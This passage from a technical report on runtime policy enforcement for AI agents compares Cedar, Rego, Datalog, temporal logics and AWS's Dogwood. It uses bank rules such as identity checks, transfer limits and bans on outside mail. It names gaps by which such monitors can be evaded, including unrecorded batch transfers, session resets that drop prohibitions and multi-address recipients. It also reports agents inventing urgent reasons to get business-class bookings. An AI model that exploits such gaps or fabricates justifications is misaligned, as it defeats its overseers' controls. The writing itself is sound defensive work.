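The host can close the gap by adding the transfer to the record before the decision and removing it if the transfer is denied or fails, as long as no other call can read the record halfway through. If the developer leaves out the removal, blocked attempts count towards the limit. That is one of the two readings of R4 the bank had to choose between, so one line of host code can change what the clause means while the Cedar rule stays the same.

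Reviewers may never see that line. The Cedar rule contains the name `recent_transfers`, and an auditor has to trust that the number matches the name. Suppose the bank adds the `transfer_batch` tool from the previous section and its developers forget to call `record_transfer`. The count stays at zero however many batches the agent sends. The rule still passes Cedar's validator, since the field is present and is an integer, and the analysis tool examines only the decision. According to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.cedar.cedar_authorization*, the built-in counter mixes the counts of agents that share one Cedar handler, and the `reset_call_counts` method sets them all to zero. To test R4 properly, the bank has to run whole traces through the host code and the Cedar rule together.

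A new clause may also need a fact that nobody stored. If the bank later limits transfers to three per payee, a list of times is not enough, because it contains no payees. A developer has to extend the update step, and calls made before the change will be missing from the new record. With a full event list, the Rego author can write the clause immediately if the events include the payee. Zwerdling and colleagues handle this problem while building the guards, with a pipeline that sets aside any rule a guard could not check from the arguments, the chat history or earlier tool calls, and attaches an explanation for a human expert.

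### Datalog rules over recorded events

Palumbo and colleagues compute the summaries in the policy instead of in the host program. Their system, FORGE, was originally called PCAS, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) expands as Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as raw facts. When the engine decides on a call, it uses the policy's Datalog rules to derive further facts from them.

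R2, which requires an identity check before the agent reads a customer's account, could look like this in a notation close to the paper's:

```
Verified(c) :-
    CurrentDepends(id),
    ToolResult(id, "verify_identity", args),
    is_confirmation_response(id),
    c = argument(args, "customer").

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "read_account"),
    not Verified(tool_arg(a, "customer")).
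```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". The first rule makes `Verified(c)` true if the current call depends on a successful identity check for customer *c*. The second denies `read_account` for any customer without that fact. In a Cedar version, host code would have to set a flag for each verified customer, whereas here the policy itself defines "verified".

FORGE still needs host code to record events, but that code contains no logic for particular clauses. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so a missing record of an identity check makes R2 too strict, while a missing `open_document` event makes R6 too lax because the engine would find no confidential document.

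#### Order

Datalog has no operator for "before" or "since". FORGE supplies the order as facts instead, in a graph with an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A model's reply, for example, depends on all the messages in the history it received. Palumbo and colleagues use the graph to make a coding agent run a security scan after its edits and before it publishes them with `git push`. In simplified form:

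```
Covered(e)   :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- IsPush(a), Uncovered(_).
```

Suppose the agent edits file A, runs a scan that passes, edits file B and then tries to push. The scan depends on the edit to A, so that edit is covered. The edit to B came after the scan, so no scan depends on it and the engine denies the push.

An event can come before a request without the request depending on it. If another agent obtained an approval a minute ago but the acting agent never received it, the request does not depend on that approval. A company usually wants a rule to ignore such an approval, but ignoring events this way does not work for R4. Two transfers in the same batch do not depend on each other, so a rule that counts only dependencies would miss one when it decides on the other. The rule could instead count every transfer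 in the graph, but FORGE waits only until its record contains everything the request depends on, so other transfers may still be missing when it decides. Palumbo and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in that guarantee, where one recorded function starts several tasks at once and the engine decides before all their events have arrived.

Dependencies can form chains of any length, such as from a file to a message to another agent's call. Datalog follows these chains with recursive rules, and a Rego author could pass in the same dependencies as a graph and search it with `graph.reachable`. Palumbo and colleagues describe Cedar and OPA as systems for resources with little or no state, but much of what FORGE adds is the software that collects the graph.

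#### Time

Datalog also has no built-in notion of time. An author can treat timestamps as ordinary numbers, so R4 is possible if the recording software supplies the time of each event and the current time:

```
Recent(id) :-
    ToolResult(id, "transfer", _),
    EventTime(id, t), Now(n), n - t < 300.

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "transfer"),
    k = count : { Recent(_) }, k >= 3.
```

Sums work the same way. One of the paper's rules adds up the sizes of all unscanned edits and blocks further editing once the total passes 1,000 lines. Palumbo and colleagues still list time as a weakness of their language and suggest adding operators from metric first-order temporal logic, which has built-in time windows, so that policy authors don't have to do arithmetic on timestamps. That would make rate limits easier to write and read, but the Datalog version above already expresses R4 for the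 events it receives.

R7 remains out of reach, because FORGE, like the Python guards, runs its rules only when the agent attempts an action.

### When supplied history is the better choice

Passing in a summary works well for a clause that needs one simple fact from one place. For R6, the `open_document` tool can set a flag when it returns a confidential document. No other code needs to change the flag, so a developer can check the update step in a minute.

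Summarizing the history works less well when many clauses depend on different facts about the same events, because each clause may need its own summary and update code. AWS argues for temporal policies partly because they let policy writers set rules about a session without tracking events in agent or tool code. A company that prefers to stay with Rego can get some of this benefit by keeping a single event list.

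Jinno favours running Cedar in the agent's own process for rules about local tools or session state, and using a gateway for rules that several agents share. The in-process check needs no extra network call, but a gateway is harder to bypass if it is the only route to the tools.

Supplying the history as data works best when the state is already in a database. The bank's ledger records every completed transfer from every session, and the bank has to keep it accurate whether or not it uses agents. R5, the $5,000 limit over 24 hours, therefore needs no separate update step. The host queries the ledger for the 24-hour total, adds any transfers still in progress, and passes the sum to a Cedar rule that checks it against the limit. A temporal rule in AWS's gateway would miss transfers from the agent's earlier sessions.

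## Temporal logics over tool-call traces, from LTL to Dogwood

The summaries in the previous section came mostly from host code that a developer wrote for particular clauses. With a temporal logic, the policy author writes a formula about the trace, and the monitor derives from it what to store. The more a logic can express, the more its monitor has to store. The monitor needs only one bit for R6, but for R5 it needs the time and amount of every transfer in the past day.

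### Linear temporal logic

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about running programs, and linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of that work. An LTL formula describes a sequence of positions numbered from 0, and in a tool-call trace each position is one event. Formulas are built from atoms, which are statements that are true or false at each position. For the bank, `opened_confidential` is true wherever `open_document` returns a confidential document, and `outside_mail` is true wherever the agent requests mail to an outside address.

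Besides "not", "and", "or" and "implies", LTL has operators that refer to other positions.

| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| `next p` | p is true at position *i* + 1 |
| `p until q` | q is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and p is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| `eventually p` | p is true at *i* or at some later position |
| `always p` | p is true at *i* and at every later position |

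Here p and q can be atoms or whole formulas. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. R6, the ban on outside mail after a confidential document, looks like this:

```
always (opened_confidential implies always not outside_mail)
```

The monitor for R6 starts in a state that means "nothing confidential opened yet". When the agent opens a confidential document, the monitor moves permanently to a second state, in which any outside mail is a violation. Every LTL formula has a monitor whose number of states does not depend on the length of the trace, although in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

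LTL was designed for infinite sequences, but an agent's session ends. LTLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied in an influential 2013 paper, keeps the same operators but gives the trace a last position. This changes what some formulas mean. At the last position, `next p` is false whatever p is, because there is no next event. On an infinite sequence, `always eventually signed_out` means that the user signs out infinitely often. On a finite trace it means only that the last event is a sign-out, because `eventually signed_out` must also hold at the last position, where no later event can satisfy it. A policy author who copies a formula from a textbook on infinite sequences may therefore get a different rule from the one the textbook describes.

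### Past operators

An enforcement point has to decide at the newest event in the trace, so formulas for it are easier to write with operators that refer to earlier positions.

| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| `once p` | p is true at *i* or at some earlier position |
| `p since q` | q is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*, and p is true at every position after *j* up to and including *i* |

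With `once`, R6 becomes a condition on each outgoing mail:

```
always (outside_mail implies not once opened_confidential)
```

The monitor can update both operators from one event to the next without rereading the trace:

```
once p   is true now if:  p is true now, or "once p" was true before
p since q is true now if: q is true now, or
                          p is true now and "p since q" was true before
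```

Each operator in the formula therefore requires one bit of state. The first section's trace illustrates this with a confirmation that can be used only once. Let `confirmed` be true when the customer confirms a payment and `transfer_done` when a transfer returns a result. The condition for a transfer is `(not transfer_done) since confirmed`.

| Time | Event | Value of the condition |
|---|---|---|
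| 10:01:20 | request `ask_confirmation` | false |
| 10:01:55 | response `ask_confirmation`, confirmed: true | true |
| 10:02:01 | request `transfer` | true, so the call goes through |
| 10:02:03 | response `transfer` | false |
| 10:04:30 | request `transfer` | false, so the enforcement point blocks it |

This version ignores the payee and the amount. A confirmation for Alder would also let through a payment to Birch, because an atom contains no data.

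### The limits of LTL

Past operators make formulas shorter but do not make LTL more powerful, as long as one evaluates the formula at position 0. Dov Gabbay, Amir Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi proved this in 1980. For example, "every outside mail needs an earlier approval" is `always (outside_mail implies once approved)`. Without past operators, the same rule is:

```
((not outside_mail) until approved) or (always not outside_mail)
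```

Some formulas grow much more than this one. Nicolas Markey showed in 2003 that removing the past operators can make a formula exponentially longer.

If a formula has only future operators and an enforcement point evaluates it at the current request instead of at position 0, earlier events cannot affect the result. The formula then fails the two-history test, just as a stateless rule does.

In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Hans Kamp compared these operators with first-order logic over ordered positions, in which a formula can use "for some position", "for every position" and "earlier than". Every temporal formula can be translated into this logic. For example, `once p` at position *x* becomes "there is a position *y* ≤ *x* at which p is true", and `p since q` becomes "there is a position *y* ≤ *x* at which q is true, and p is true at every *z* with *y* < *z* ≤ *x*". Kamp proved the converse,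 that `until` and `since` can express every property that first-order logic can. So if a policy author can state a clause in this logic, using only yes-or-no facts about events and their order, some LTL formula expresses it, although it may be long.

Some simple properties lie outside both logics. Suppose the bank wants a second employee to review every second transfer. A program can apply this rule with a single bit that flips at each transfer, but no LTL formula can express it, because LTL cannot distinguish an even number of transfers from an odd number in general. Pierre Wolper found this kind of gap in 1983. His example was the property that p is true at every even-numbered position and may be true or false elsewhere. The proof runs as follows:

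1. Take a formula with *n* `next` operators, and consider sequences in which p is false at exactly one position.
2. Wolper showed that the formula has the same truth value for all such sequences in which the false position comes after position *n*.
3. Positions *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 both qualify, and one of them is even and the other odd.
4. The property fails if the false position is even and holds if it is odd, so the formula does not express the property.

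LTL can still count up to a fixed number. A cap of three transfers per session rules out four transfers in a row of positions, however far apart:

```
not eventually (transfer and next eventually (transfer and
    next eventually (transfer and next eventually transfer)))
```

An LTL formula that caps transfers at fifty has to include `transfer` fifty-one times. Wolper's limit matters little in practice, since few companies probably want rules about even numbers. LTL's inability to refer to customers, minutes or dollars is a much bigger problem.

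### Variables for customers and payees

To write R2 in LTL, the bank would need separate atoms for each customer, such as `verified_C17` and `verified_C42`, and a longer formula whenever somebody opened an account. First-order temporal logic replaces atoms with predicates that take arguments, and adds "for every" and "for some" over values:

```
always for every c: (read_account(c) implies once verified(c))
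```

Whether such a formula is true depends on the position and on the values of its variables. `verified(c)` is true at a position if the event there is a successful identity check of customer *c*. "For some *c*, p" is true if at least one value of *c* makes p true, and "for every *c*, p" is true if every value does. The correlation in R2 comes from using the same variable in both predicates.

For `once`, the monitor now stores a set instead of a bit. In the first section's trace, the set of verified customers is empty until 09:58:41 and then contains C17, so a request to read C42's account would be a violation. For `since`, the monitor adds a value when the right-hand side becomes true for it and removes the value when the left-hand side fails. For R3, it would add the payee and amount at each confirmation and remove them once that payment has gone through. Storage grows with the number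 of different values, so a session that verifies ten thousand customers leaves ten thousand entries.

Variables also allow formulas that a monitor cannot evaluate in this way. `not verified(c)` on its own is true for every customer who has not passed the check, including all the possible names the monitor has never received, so the monitor cannot store the matching values as a finite set. It can evaluate `read_account(c) and not once verified(c)`, because the request supplies the customer. Practical monitors usually restrict authors to formulas like this one, where another part of the formula limits the variable's values.

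### Time windows

The positions in a trace put events in order but do not measure the time between them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) gives each position a timestamp and each temporal operator a window. `once within 1h p` is true if p is true now or was true at an earlier position whose timestamp is at most an hour old. The lapse in R3 then needs only a small addition:

```
always for every p, a:
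    (transfer(p, a) implies once within 1h confirmed(p, a))
```

The monitor now has to store when payments were confirmed, not only which ones, because a confirmation can expire while nothing happens in the trace. For R3, the time of each payment's latest confirmation is enough, because if that confirmation has expired, so have all the earlier ones.

A monitor needs more storage when the window has a minimum age. Suppose the bank accepts only confirmations between ten minutes and an hour old, to give customers time to reconsider. If a customer confirms a payment at 09:30 and again at 10:15, a transfer at 10:20 is valid because of the first confirmation, though the second is too recent. A monitor that kept only the latest confirmation time would wrongly block the transfer, so it has to keep a list of times.

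### Counting and adding

Small limits do not strictly require a counting operator. If every transfer has an ID, MFOTL can express "at least three transfers in the last five minutes" with three variables:

```
for some x, y, z:  x ≠ y and x ≠ z and y ≠ z
    and once within 5m transfer(x)
    and once within 5m transfer(y)
    and once within 5m transfer(z)
```

A threshold of *k* takes *k* variables and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 inequalities. Three transfers need three inequalities, but fifty need 1,225. Sums of money are harder still, because nobody knows in advance how many payments will make up $5,000. Aggregation operators solve both problems by computing a number from the events that match a formula:

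```
n     = count of x such that once within 5m transfer(x)
total = sum of a over all (x, a) such that once within 24h transfer(x, a)
```

The sum includes the ID so that two transfers of $400 are counted separately. An aggregation is usually defined over the distinct combinations of values that satisfy the formula, so a sum over amounts alone would count the two transfers as one. The same mistake occurs in Rego when an author collects the amounts in a set, with curly brackets, instead of an array, with square ones.

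The monitor needs only a running total when there is no window, but a window requires it to also track how much to subtract when an old payment drops out. As the previous section showed, storing the times of three transfers is enough for R4. R5 has no such small bound on the number of stored transfers, since 500,000 one-cent transfers would still be within its $5,000 limit.

### Agent-C and AgentLTL

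Two research languages for agents fall at different points on this scale. Agent-C, which checks calls while the model is still generating them, has the operators `Before` and `After` for order and the quantifiers `Forall` and `Exists` for values. It translates each rule into first-order logic and passes the result to a solver, a program that finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. In such a translation, R2 becomes "for every position *j* and customer *c*, if event *j* reads *c*'s account, then *c* passed the identity check at some position *i* < *j*". As in the routine direction of Kamp's theorem, this goes from temporal to first-order logic, but the formula also quantifies over customers.

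Running a solver takes more computation than looking up a customer in a set of verified customers. Unless the system summarizes the past first, the solver's formula refers to the recorded events and grows with the session. But a solver can also search for arguments that would satisfy the rule, which helps if the system is meant to get the model to produce an allowed call instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

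AgentLTL combines LTLf with quantifiers over values found in the trace. If a trace contains the customers C17 and C42, "for every customer" expands to two copies of the formula, and a monitor can run a small automaton for each. When a new customer appears, the monitor must first run the new automaton on earlier events that concern every customer, such as a supervisor's order suspending all account access.

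Restricting quantifiers to values in the trace keeps their range finite, but it also makes some clauses impossible to express. "Write to every customer on today's review list" may cover customers the agent never looked up, whose names are therefore missing from the trace. To cover them, the host program would have to record the list as an event at the start of the session. AgentLTL can, however, state a duty such as R7, because LTLf has `eventually`.

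### Rules and events in Dogwood

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, supports variables, time windows and aggregation, but only over the past. Its rules are Cedar rules with an additional kind of condition, which the author writes in a `when temporal` block. Suppose the bank lets its assistant answer a dispute only if it has read the same customer's account in the last half hour:

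```
permit (principal, action == Action::"answer_dispute", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 30m Action::"read_account"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer
    }
};
```

In AWS's gateway, the action names are longer because they include the service and the tool's target. `formerly within 30m` is the windowed `once` from above. The predicate after it names an action, a kind of event and the fields that must match. The last field links the two calls by matching `input.customer` from the earlier event with `context.input.customer` from the current request.

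Besides inputs and outputs, each recorded event includes the principal who made the call, the resource and a request ID. The schema ties each event to the current session, so policy authors do not have to write that condition. According to AWS, however, they must include `eventResource: resource` in every predicate.

One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after the policy engine denies a balance lookup. A denied lookup and a failed one both produce an error event with no outputs, so the rule would also block transfers after a lookup that failed because the bank's system was down.

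The example above also needs a `permit` rule for `read_account`. Dogwood denies by default, so without that rule the engine would refuse the read and record an error. The condition on a response would then never match, and the assistant could never answer a dispute. The cause may be hard to find, because the rule that looks broken is correct and the missing one is for another tool.

### Since, count and sum in Dogwood

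`since within` works like the `since` operator of temporal logic. The condition `!A since within 1h B` is true if an event matching B occurred in the last hour and none matching A has occurred after it. AWS uses it for single-use approvals, which a completed transfer consumes, and for conditions that a later event can cancel.

Counts look more complicated. This rule stops the assistant from opening more than five disputes in ten minutes:

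```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"open_dispute", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint). where
            (formerly within 10m
                (Action::"open_dispute"::request{
                    eventResource: resource} && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 5
};
```

`tp(t)` sets *t* to the matched event's position in the trace, and `count` counts the distinct values of *t*. `exists (n: Long)` names the result *n* so that the rule can compare it with five. A sum has the same form but ranges over pairs of amount and position, so it counts two equal payments separately.

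These formulas are easy to get wrong. In an AWS walkthrough for a private bank, a formula meant to cap the total value of trades at $60,000 per session adds up the `cost` field of `get_market_price` requests, so it totals price lookups and ignores the trades. A validator could catch this mistake only if the price tool has no `cost` field.

Another trap is that the current request counts as part of the history, so the threshold above is "more than five" and not "five or more". If a rule meant to prevent repeated calls forbids `open_dispute` whenever there was an `open_dispute` request in the last minute, each request matches itself and the engine blocks the tool forever. Matching on responses avoids this, because the current call has not returned anything yet.

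Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL. InfoQ reports that the common operators are macros, shorthand for longer expressions in the core. It lists `formerly`, `count_within`, `count_distinct_within` and `sum_within`, while the gateway's documentation uses the long form for counts and sums. The difference may matter for approvals by several people. The documentation warns that a count of two approvals does not show that two different people gave them, since `count` adds up events. `count_distinct_within` counts different values, so the language itself seems able to handle this case better than the gateway's examples do.

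Dogwood's August release lacked windows tied to the clock or calendar, and rules about what must eventually happen. InfoQ lists both as planned. Until Dogwood has clock or calendar windows, a limit of $100 "a day" has to mean the last 24 hours, not the time since midnight. Dogwood also cannot express R7 as the bank wrote it without rules about what must eventually happen.

### From a temporal condition to a Cedar decision

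InfoQ describes how a temporal condition becomes a field in the Cedar context. For the dispute rule, the Cedar part would look roughly like this, with an invented field name:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"answer_dispute", resource)
when { context.recent_account_read };
```

When the agent asks to answer a dispute for C17, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition over the recorded events and sets `recent_account_read` to true or false. Cedar then decides as usual, so a `forbid` still overrides a `permit`. A Dogwood rule can also include ordinary Cedar conditions and checks by AWS's content filters, and it applies only if they all hold.

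As in the previous section, the work is divided into an update step and a decision, but the engine now derives the field from the formula, so nobody has to write `record_transfer` or remember to call it from a new tool. A rule about `transfer` still misses payments made through `transfer_batch`, but a reviewer can see that in the rule.

In theory, a monitor for the dispute rule needs to store only one timestamp per customer, but the engine may store more. According to InfoQ, AWS warns that the time to evaluate a condition can depend on the length of the event log, which suggests that the engine searches stored events. AWS's walkthrough similarly begins each decision with a query for the recorded actions, inputs and outputs that the policies need.

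### Sessions and quotas in AWS's service

Running Dogwood on real traffic requires a tamper-proof event log. InfoQ reports that, according to the repository, users must provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and strict separation between different customers' histories. InfoQ also reports that AWS intends its reference interpreter for testing, not production. AWS's gateway provides the log as part of a hosted service, which has its own restrictions.

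The gateway does not generate session IDs. According to the AWS documentation, if a policy engine contains a temporal policy, a request without a session ID fails with a validation error. The walkthrough adds that a session is tied to a user's identity as well as to an ID, so two users with the same ID have separate histories. It also states that the service handles only one authorization request per session at a time. If the rule counts requests, two transfers in the same session therefore cannot both pass using the same outdated count. Responses arrive later, and AWS advises callers to wait for a response before sending a call that depends on it.

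Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the engine's open sessions. The next request with an old session ID fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS explains that the recorded history no longer matches the rules. This avoids a problem from the previous section, where a new clause needed a fact that nobody had stored.

When a rule depends on an earlier event, an empty history makes a `permit` stricter, so customers have to pass the identity check again, but it makes a `forbid` laxer. If the assistant opened a confidential document before the bank changed an unrelated policy, the new session has no record of that, and R6 no longer blocks outside mail. The document's text may still be in the model's context. The bank can avoid this by also clearing the agent's conversation whenever a session ends.

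The service also has three quotas:

| Quota | Limit |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Time window of a temporal condition | 24 hours |

Twenty-five policies are plenty for the bank's seven clauses. A company such as LoanLogics, with thousands of lender policies to check, could exceed that limit, though many of those policies may concern single requests and so need no temporal condition. An author can often work around the limit of three operators. If a transfer requires four earlier steps, four `forbid` rules can each block it `unless` a different one of those steps has happened, using four of the 25 policies.

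The 24-hour limit is harder to avoid. Every temporal condition needs a window, and according to the walkthrough, the service deletes events older than a day. A ban "for the rest of the session" therefore lasts at most 24 hours after the event that triggered it, even if the session continues. Sessions also do not extend across AWS accounts or Regions, so a company with tools in several Regions cannot write one temporal rule that covers them all.

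### The Dogwood Local Engine

By October 2026 developers could also run Dogwood on their own machines with AWS's Dogwood Local Engine. Strands Box, the sandbox from the first section, uses this engine for every decision. Help Net Security's article mentions no new operators, but it does describe a change in what Dogwood covers. A rule in the gateway can refer to calls that pass through AWS's service, while a rule in Strands Box can refer to anything that passes through the sandbox's four checkpoints on the developer's computer.

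In Help Net Security's example, an agent that handles system failures may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth post gets an HTTP 403 error that names the rule, which signals the agent to wait. Help Net Security also reports that AWS's Greenlight service can send a company's approved policies to either the gateway or Strands Box.

Strands Box was still a developer preview in October, available only for Macs with Apple chips. Brooker concedes that its interpreters and network components add code that users have to trust, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy. He also admits that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write. He replies that the best coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies instructions to help them. But a person at the bank still has to read the nested parentheses of a `count` and decide whether the rule matches the policy.

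## Ordering rules and prohibitions set off by earlier actions

R2 and R6 need no counts or sums, because each depends only on whether a certain event has already happened. R2 requires an identity check before the agent reads a customer's account ("no B until A"). R6 bans outside mail once the agent has opened a confidential document ("no B after A").

### Both rules in LTL

With operators that refer to the future, the two rules look like this:

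```
R2:  ((not read) until verified) or (always not read)
R6:  always (opened implies always not mail)
```

The atom `verified` is true where an identity check succeeds, and `read` is true where the agent requests an account. `opened` and `mail` are short for the previous section's `opened_confidential` and `outside_mail`. The second half of the R2 formula covers sessions in which nobody passes the check. Without it, every session would have to contain a successful check, even if the customer only asked about opening hours. Many tools abbreviate the whole formula with an operator called "weak until".

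With past operators, the rules differ only in their atoms and one `not`:

```
R2:  always (read implies once verified)
R6:  always (mail implies not once opened)
```

A monitor can check the future versions by rewriting them after each event to keep only what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For the past versions, it updates one bit per rule. The table shows both methods on a short session with two customers, Ann and Bob.

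| | Event | Left of R2 | Left of R6 | `once verified` | `once opened` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request `send_mail`, outside | no read until verified | no mail after opened | false | false | allow |
| 2 | response `verify_identity`, Ann, verified: true | nothing | no mail after opened | true | false | |
| 3 | request `read_account`, Ann | nothing | no mail after opened | true | false | allow |
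| 4 | response `open_document`, confidential | nothing | no mail | true | true | |
| 5 | request `read_account`, Bob | nothing | no mail | true | true | allow |
| 6 | request `send_mail`, outside | nothing | violated | true | true | deny |

Both methods give the same verdicts, and the one at event 5 is wrong. Ann passed the identity check, and that unlocked Bob's account.

### Tying the check to the right customer

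The atom `verified` contains no customer, so no rearrangement of the LTL formula will help. The repair is the variable from the previous section:

```
always for every c: (read(c) implies once verified(c))
```

After event 2, the monitor's set of verified customers contains only Ann, so it allows event 3 and blocks event 5.

A formula with variables can still have the same fault as the LTL version. For example, `read(c) implies once (for some d: verified(d))` is well formed, but it allows `read(c)` after any customer has been verified. A test with only one customer can't reveal this, so the bank should test R2 with at least two.

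The alternative is to stay in LTL and write one formula per customer. If each formula has its own monitor, this takes little storage, because each monitor needs one bit. Combining them into a single automaton is a bad idea, because it needs a separate state for every possible set of verified customers. That is 2ⁿ states for *n* customers, or more than a million for twenty. The bigger drawback is that each new customer needs a new formula. A program could generate the formula when a customer's name first appears in the trace, but this would more or less recreate the variable that LTL lacks.

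Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do something like this for travel bookings. MENTOR is software that translates a written manual into LTL and checks an agent's tool calls against it. In their example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking from *x* to *y*:

```
not (booked_train(x, y) or booked_flight(x, y))
    weak-until checked_distance(x, y)
```

If the agent tries to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking. After the agent checks and gets a result of 700 km, it may book. This check does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, because MENTOR replaces *x* and *y* with actual cities at runtime and tracks each pair separately.

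The same manual bans flights on routes under 500 km, which is a rule of R6's form:

```
always (distance_small(x, y) implies always not booked_flight(x, y))
```

Without *x* and *y*, the ordering rule would be too lax, because one check would permit every route. The prohibition would be too strict, because one short route would bar the agent from all routes.

The flight ban works only with the ordering rule, because otherwise an agent could avoid the ban by never checking the distance. The paper's formulas still leave a small gap because `checked_distance` is true for any call to the distance tool, even one that returned an error. Such a call would unlock the booking without triggering the ban. It would be safer to require that the check returned a distance.

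Some prerequisites depend on facts that an agent can invent. The manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and the route has no economy seats left. Anand and colleagues found that agents often made up the urgent reason. MENTOR therefore uses another language model to label the task description and the tool outputs, and the reason has to come from those sources.

#### When the two calls share no field

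The two calls in R2, `verify_identity` and `read_account`, are easy to correlate because both take a customer. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, however, customers identify themselves by e-mail address, or by name and postcode, and then ask about an order by its number. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes one such customer, Sofia Li, who wants to return a camera. The agent opened her order without finding out who she was, even though a language model called DynaGuard was checking its behaviour against written rules.

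Agent-C's rule for this case requires that an earlier e-mail lookup found a user and that this user owns the order. Agent-C checks ownership in the shop's data, so the order number and the user ID never have to appear in the same event. As printed, the rule accepts only the e-mail lookup. A customer who identified herself by name and postcode would satisfy the shop's policy but could not access her order unless another rule covers that method.

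Dogwood can compare the current request with the inputs and outputs of earlier events. If `read_account` took an account number, the bank could have `verify_identity` return one too and require the two to match. AWS uses this to allow transfers only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned, which also stops the agent from paying into an account number the model made up. The comparison tests only for equality, so a customer with three accounts would need three events, or a tool that takes the account number as an input.

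Some rules require an earlier action to match a later one in several fields. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, formalize a rule based on HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A hospital may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. The formula uses the same variables for the sender, the recipient, the patient and the type of information in both the consent and the transmission. Consent to send a list of medications to one insurer therefore doesn't allow the hospital to send the full medical history, or to send the list to a different insurer.

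Rules for a chain of steps can also easily fail to check that every step concerns the same customer or account. An AWS example uses two rules to require a balance lookup, then a look at the transaction history, then a transfer. Neither rule matches a customer or an account, presumably to keep the example short, so an agent could look up Ann's balance, read Bob's history and pay a third person. Each rule also has its own five-minute window, so the balance may be almost ten minutes old when the transfer goes through.

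### How much of the past the two rules need

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), introduced security automata to describe what a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each event. If an event has no next state, the monitor stops the program before the event takes place. His example bans sending messages after the program has read a file:

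| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | File read | File read |
| No file read | Anything else | No file read |
| File read | Send | None, so the monitor stops the program |
| File read | Anything else | File read |

With documents in place of files, this is R6. R2 needs more than two states because the monitor has to remember who passed the check. Schneider allows infinitely many states, and authors can describe them with variables instead of drawing them. In that style, R2 becomes:

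```
state:  verified = empty set

verify_identity response for c, verified: true   ->  add c to verified
read_account request for c, c in verified        ->  no change
any event other than a read_account request
    or a successful verify_identity response     ->  no change
```

If Bob is not in the set, a request for his account matches none of the three lines, so the monitor blocks it. The bank can run this automaton alongside the one for R6 and allow a call only if both automata allow it. This enforces both rules and adds no other restriction.

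Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that store only the set of actions they have allowed so far, without their order or how often they occurred. One of his examples is a rule that disallows *b* if *a* has already occurred, which has the form of R6. Such a monitor can also enforce R2 by checking whether the set contains the customer's identity check. Neither rule depends on the order of the earlier events. R6 needs one bit from the set, and R2 needs the names of the verified customers.

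Fong also proved that some policies can't be enforced without knowing the order of earlier actions. His example is a policy over four actions that allows only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their prefixes.

1. After *a*, *b*, the policy allows *c* next. After *b*, *a*, it allows *d* next.
2. Both histories leave the same set, {*a*, *b*}, so the monitor cannot tell them apart.
3. To allow both sequences, it has to allow *c* and *d* after either history.
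4. It therefore also lets through *abdc*, which the policy forbids.

This is the two-history test from the first section, with the set of past actions as the supplied data. R2 would fail the test if the bank added that signing out cancels an identity check. "Ann signed out, then passed the check" and "Ann passed the check, then signed out" contain the same events, but only the first should allow access to her account. The monitor can handle this by deleting Ann's check from the set when she signs out. Fong shows that monitors that delete past actions in this way can enforce more policies than monitors that only add them, though still not all that a security automaton can. R3 also needs deletion, to remove confirmations that have been used up.

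His classification depends on what an event contains. If every event includes its position in the trace, the set of events also records their order, and a monitor can reconstruct the whole history from it.

Since a set is enough for both rules, the bank could write them in ordinary Cedar, which can test whether a set contains a value. For R2:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_account", resource)
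when { context.session.verified.contains(context.customer) };
```

The host program has to add each customer to `verified` after a successful check. If it doesn't supply the set, the rule produces an error and Cedar correctly denies the request. R6 needs only a flag that `open_document` sets.

### Both rules in Dogwood

In Dogwood, the bank can write R2 as a `permit` and R6 as a `forbid`:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"verify_identity", resource);

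permit (principal, action == Action::"read_account", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"verify_identity"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
        output.verified: true
    }
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_mail", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"open_document"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
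        output.label: "confidential"
    }
}
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@bank.example" };
```

The line with `input.customer` serves the same purpose as the variable *c*. Without it, the policy still compiles, but Ann's check again opens Bob's account. The last line exempts mail within the company and assumes that `recipient` holds a single address. If the mail tool accepted several comma-separated addresses, an outside address followed by an inside one would also match the pattern.

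#### Permits that are missing or too broad

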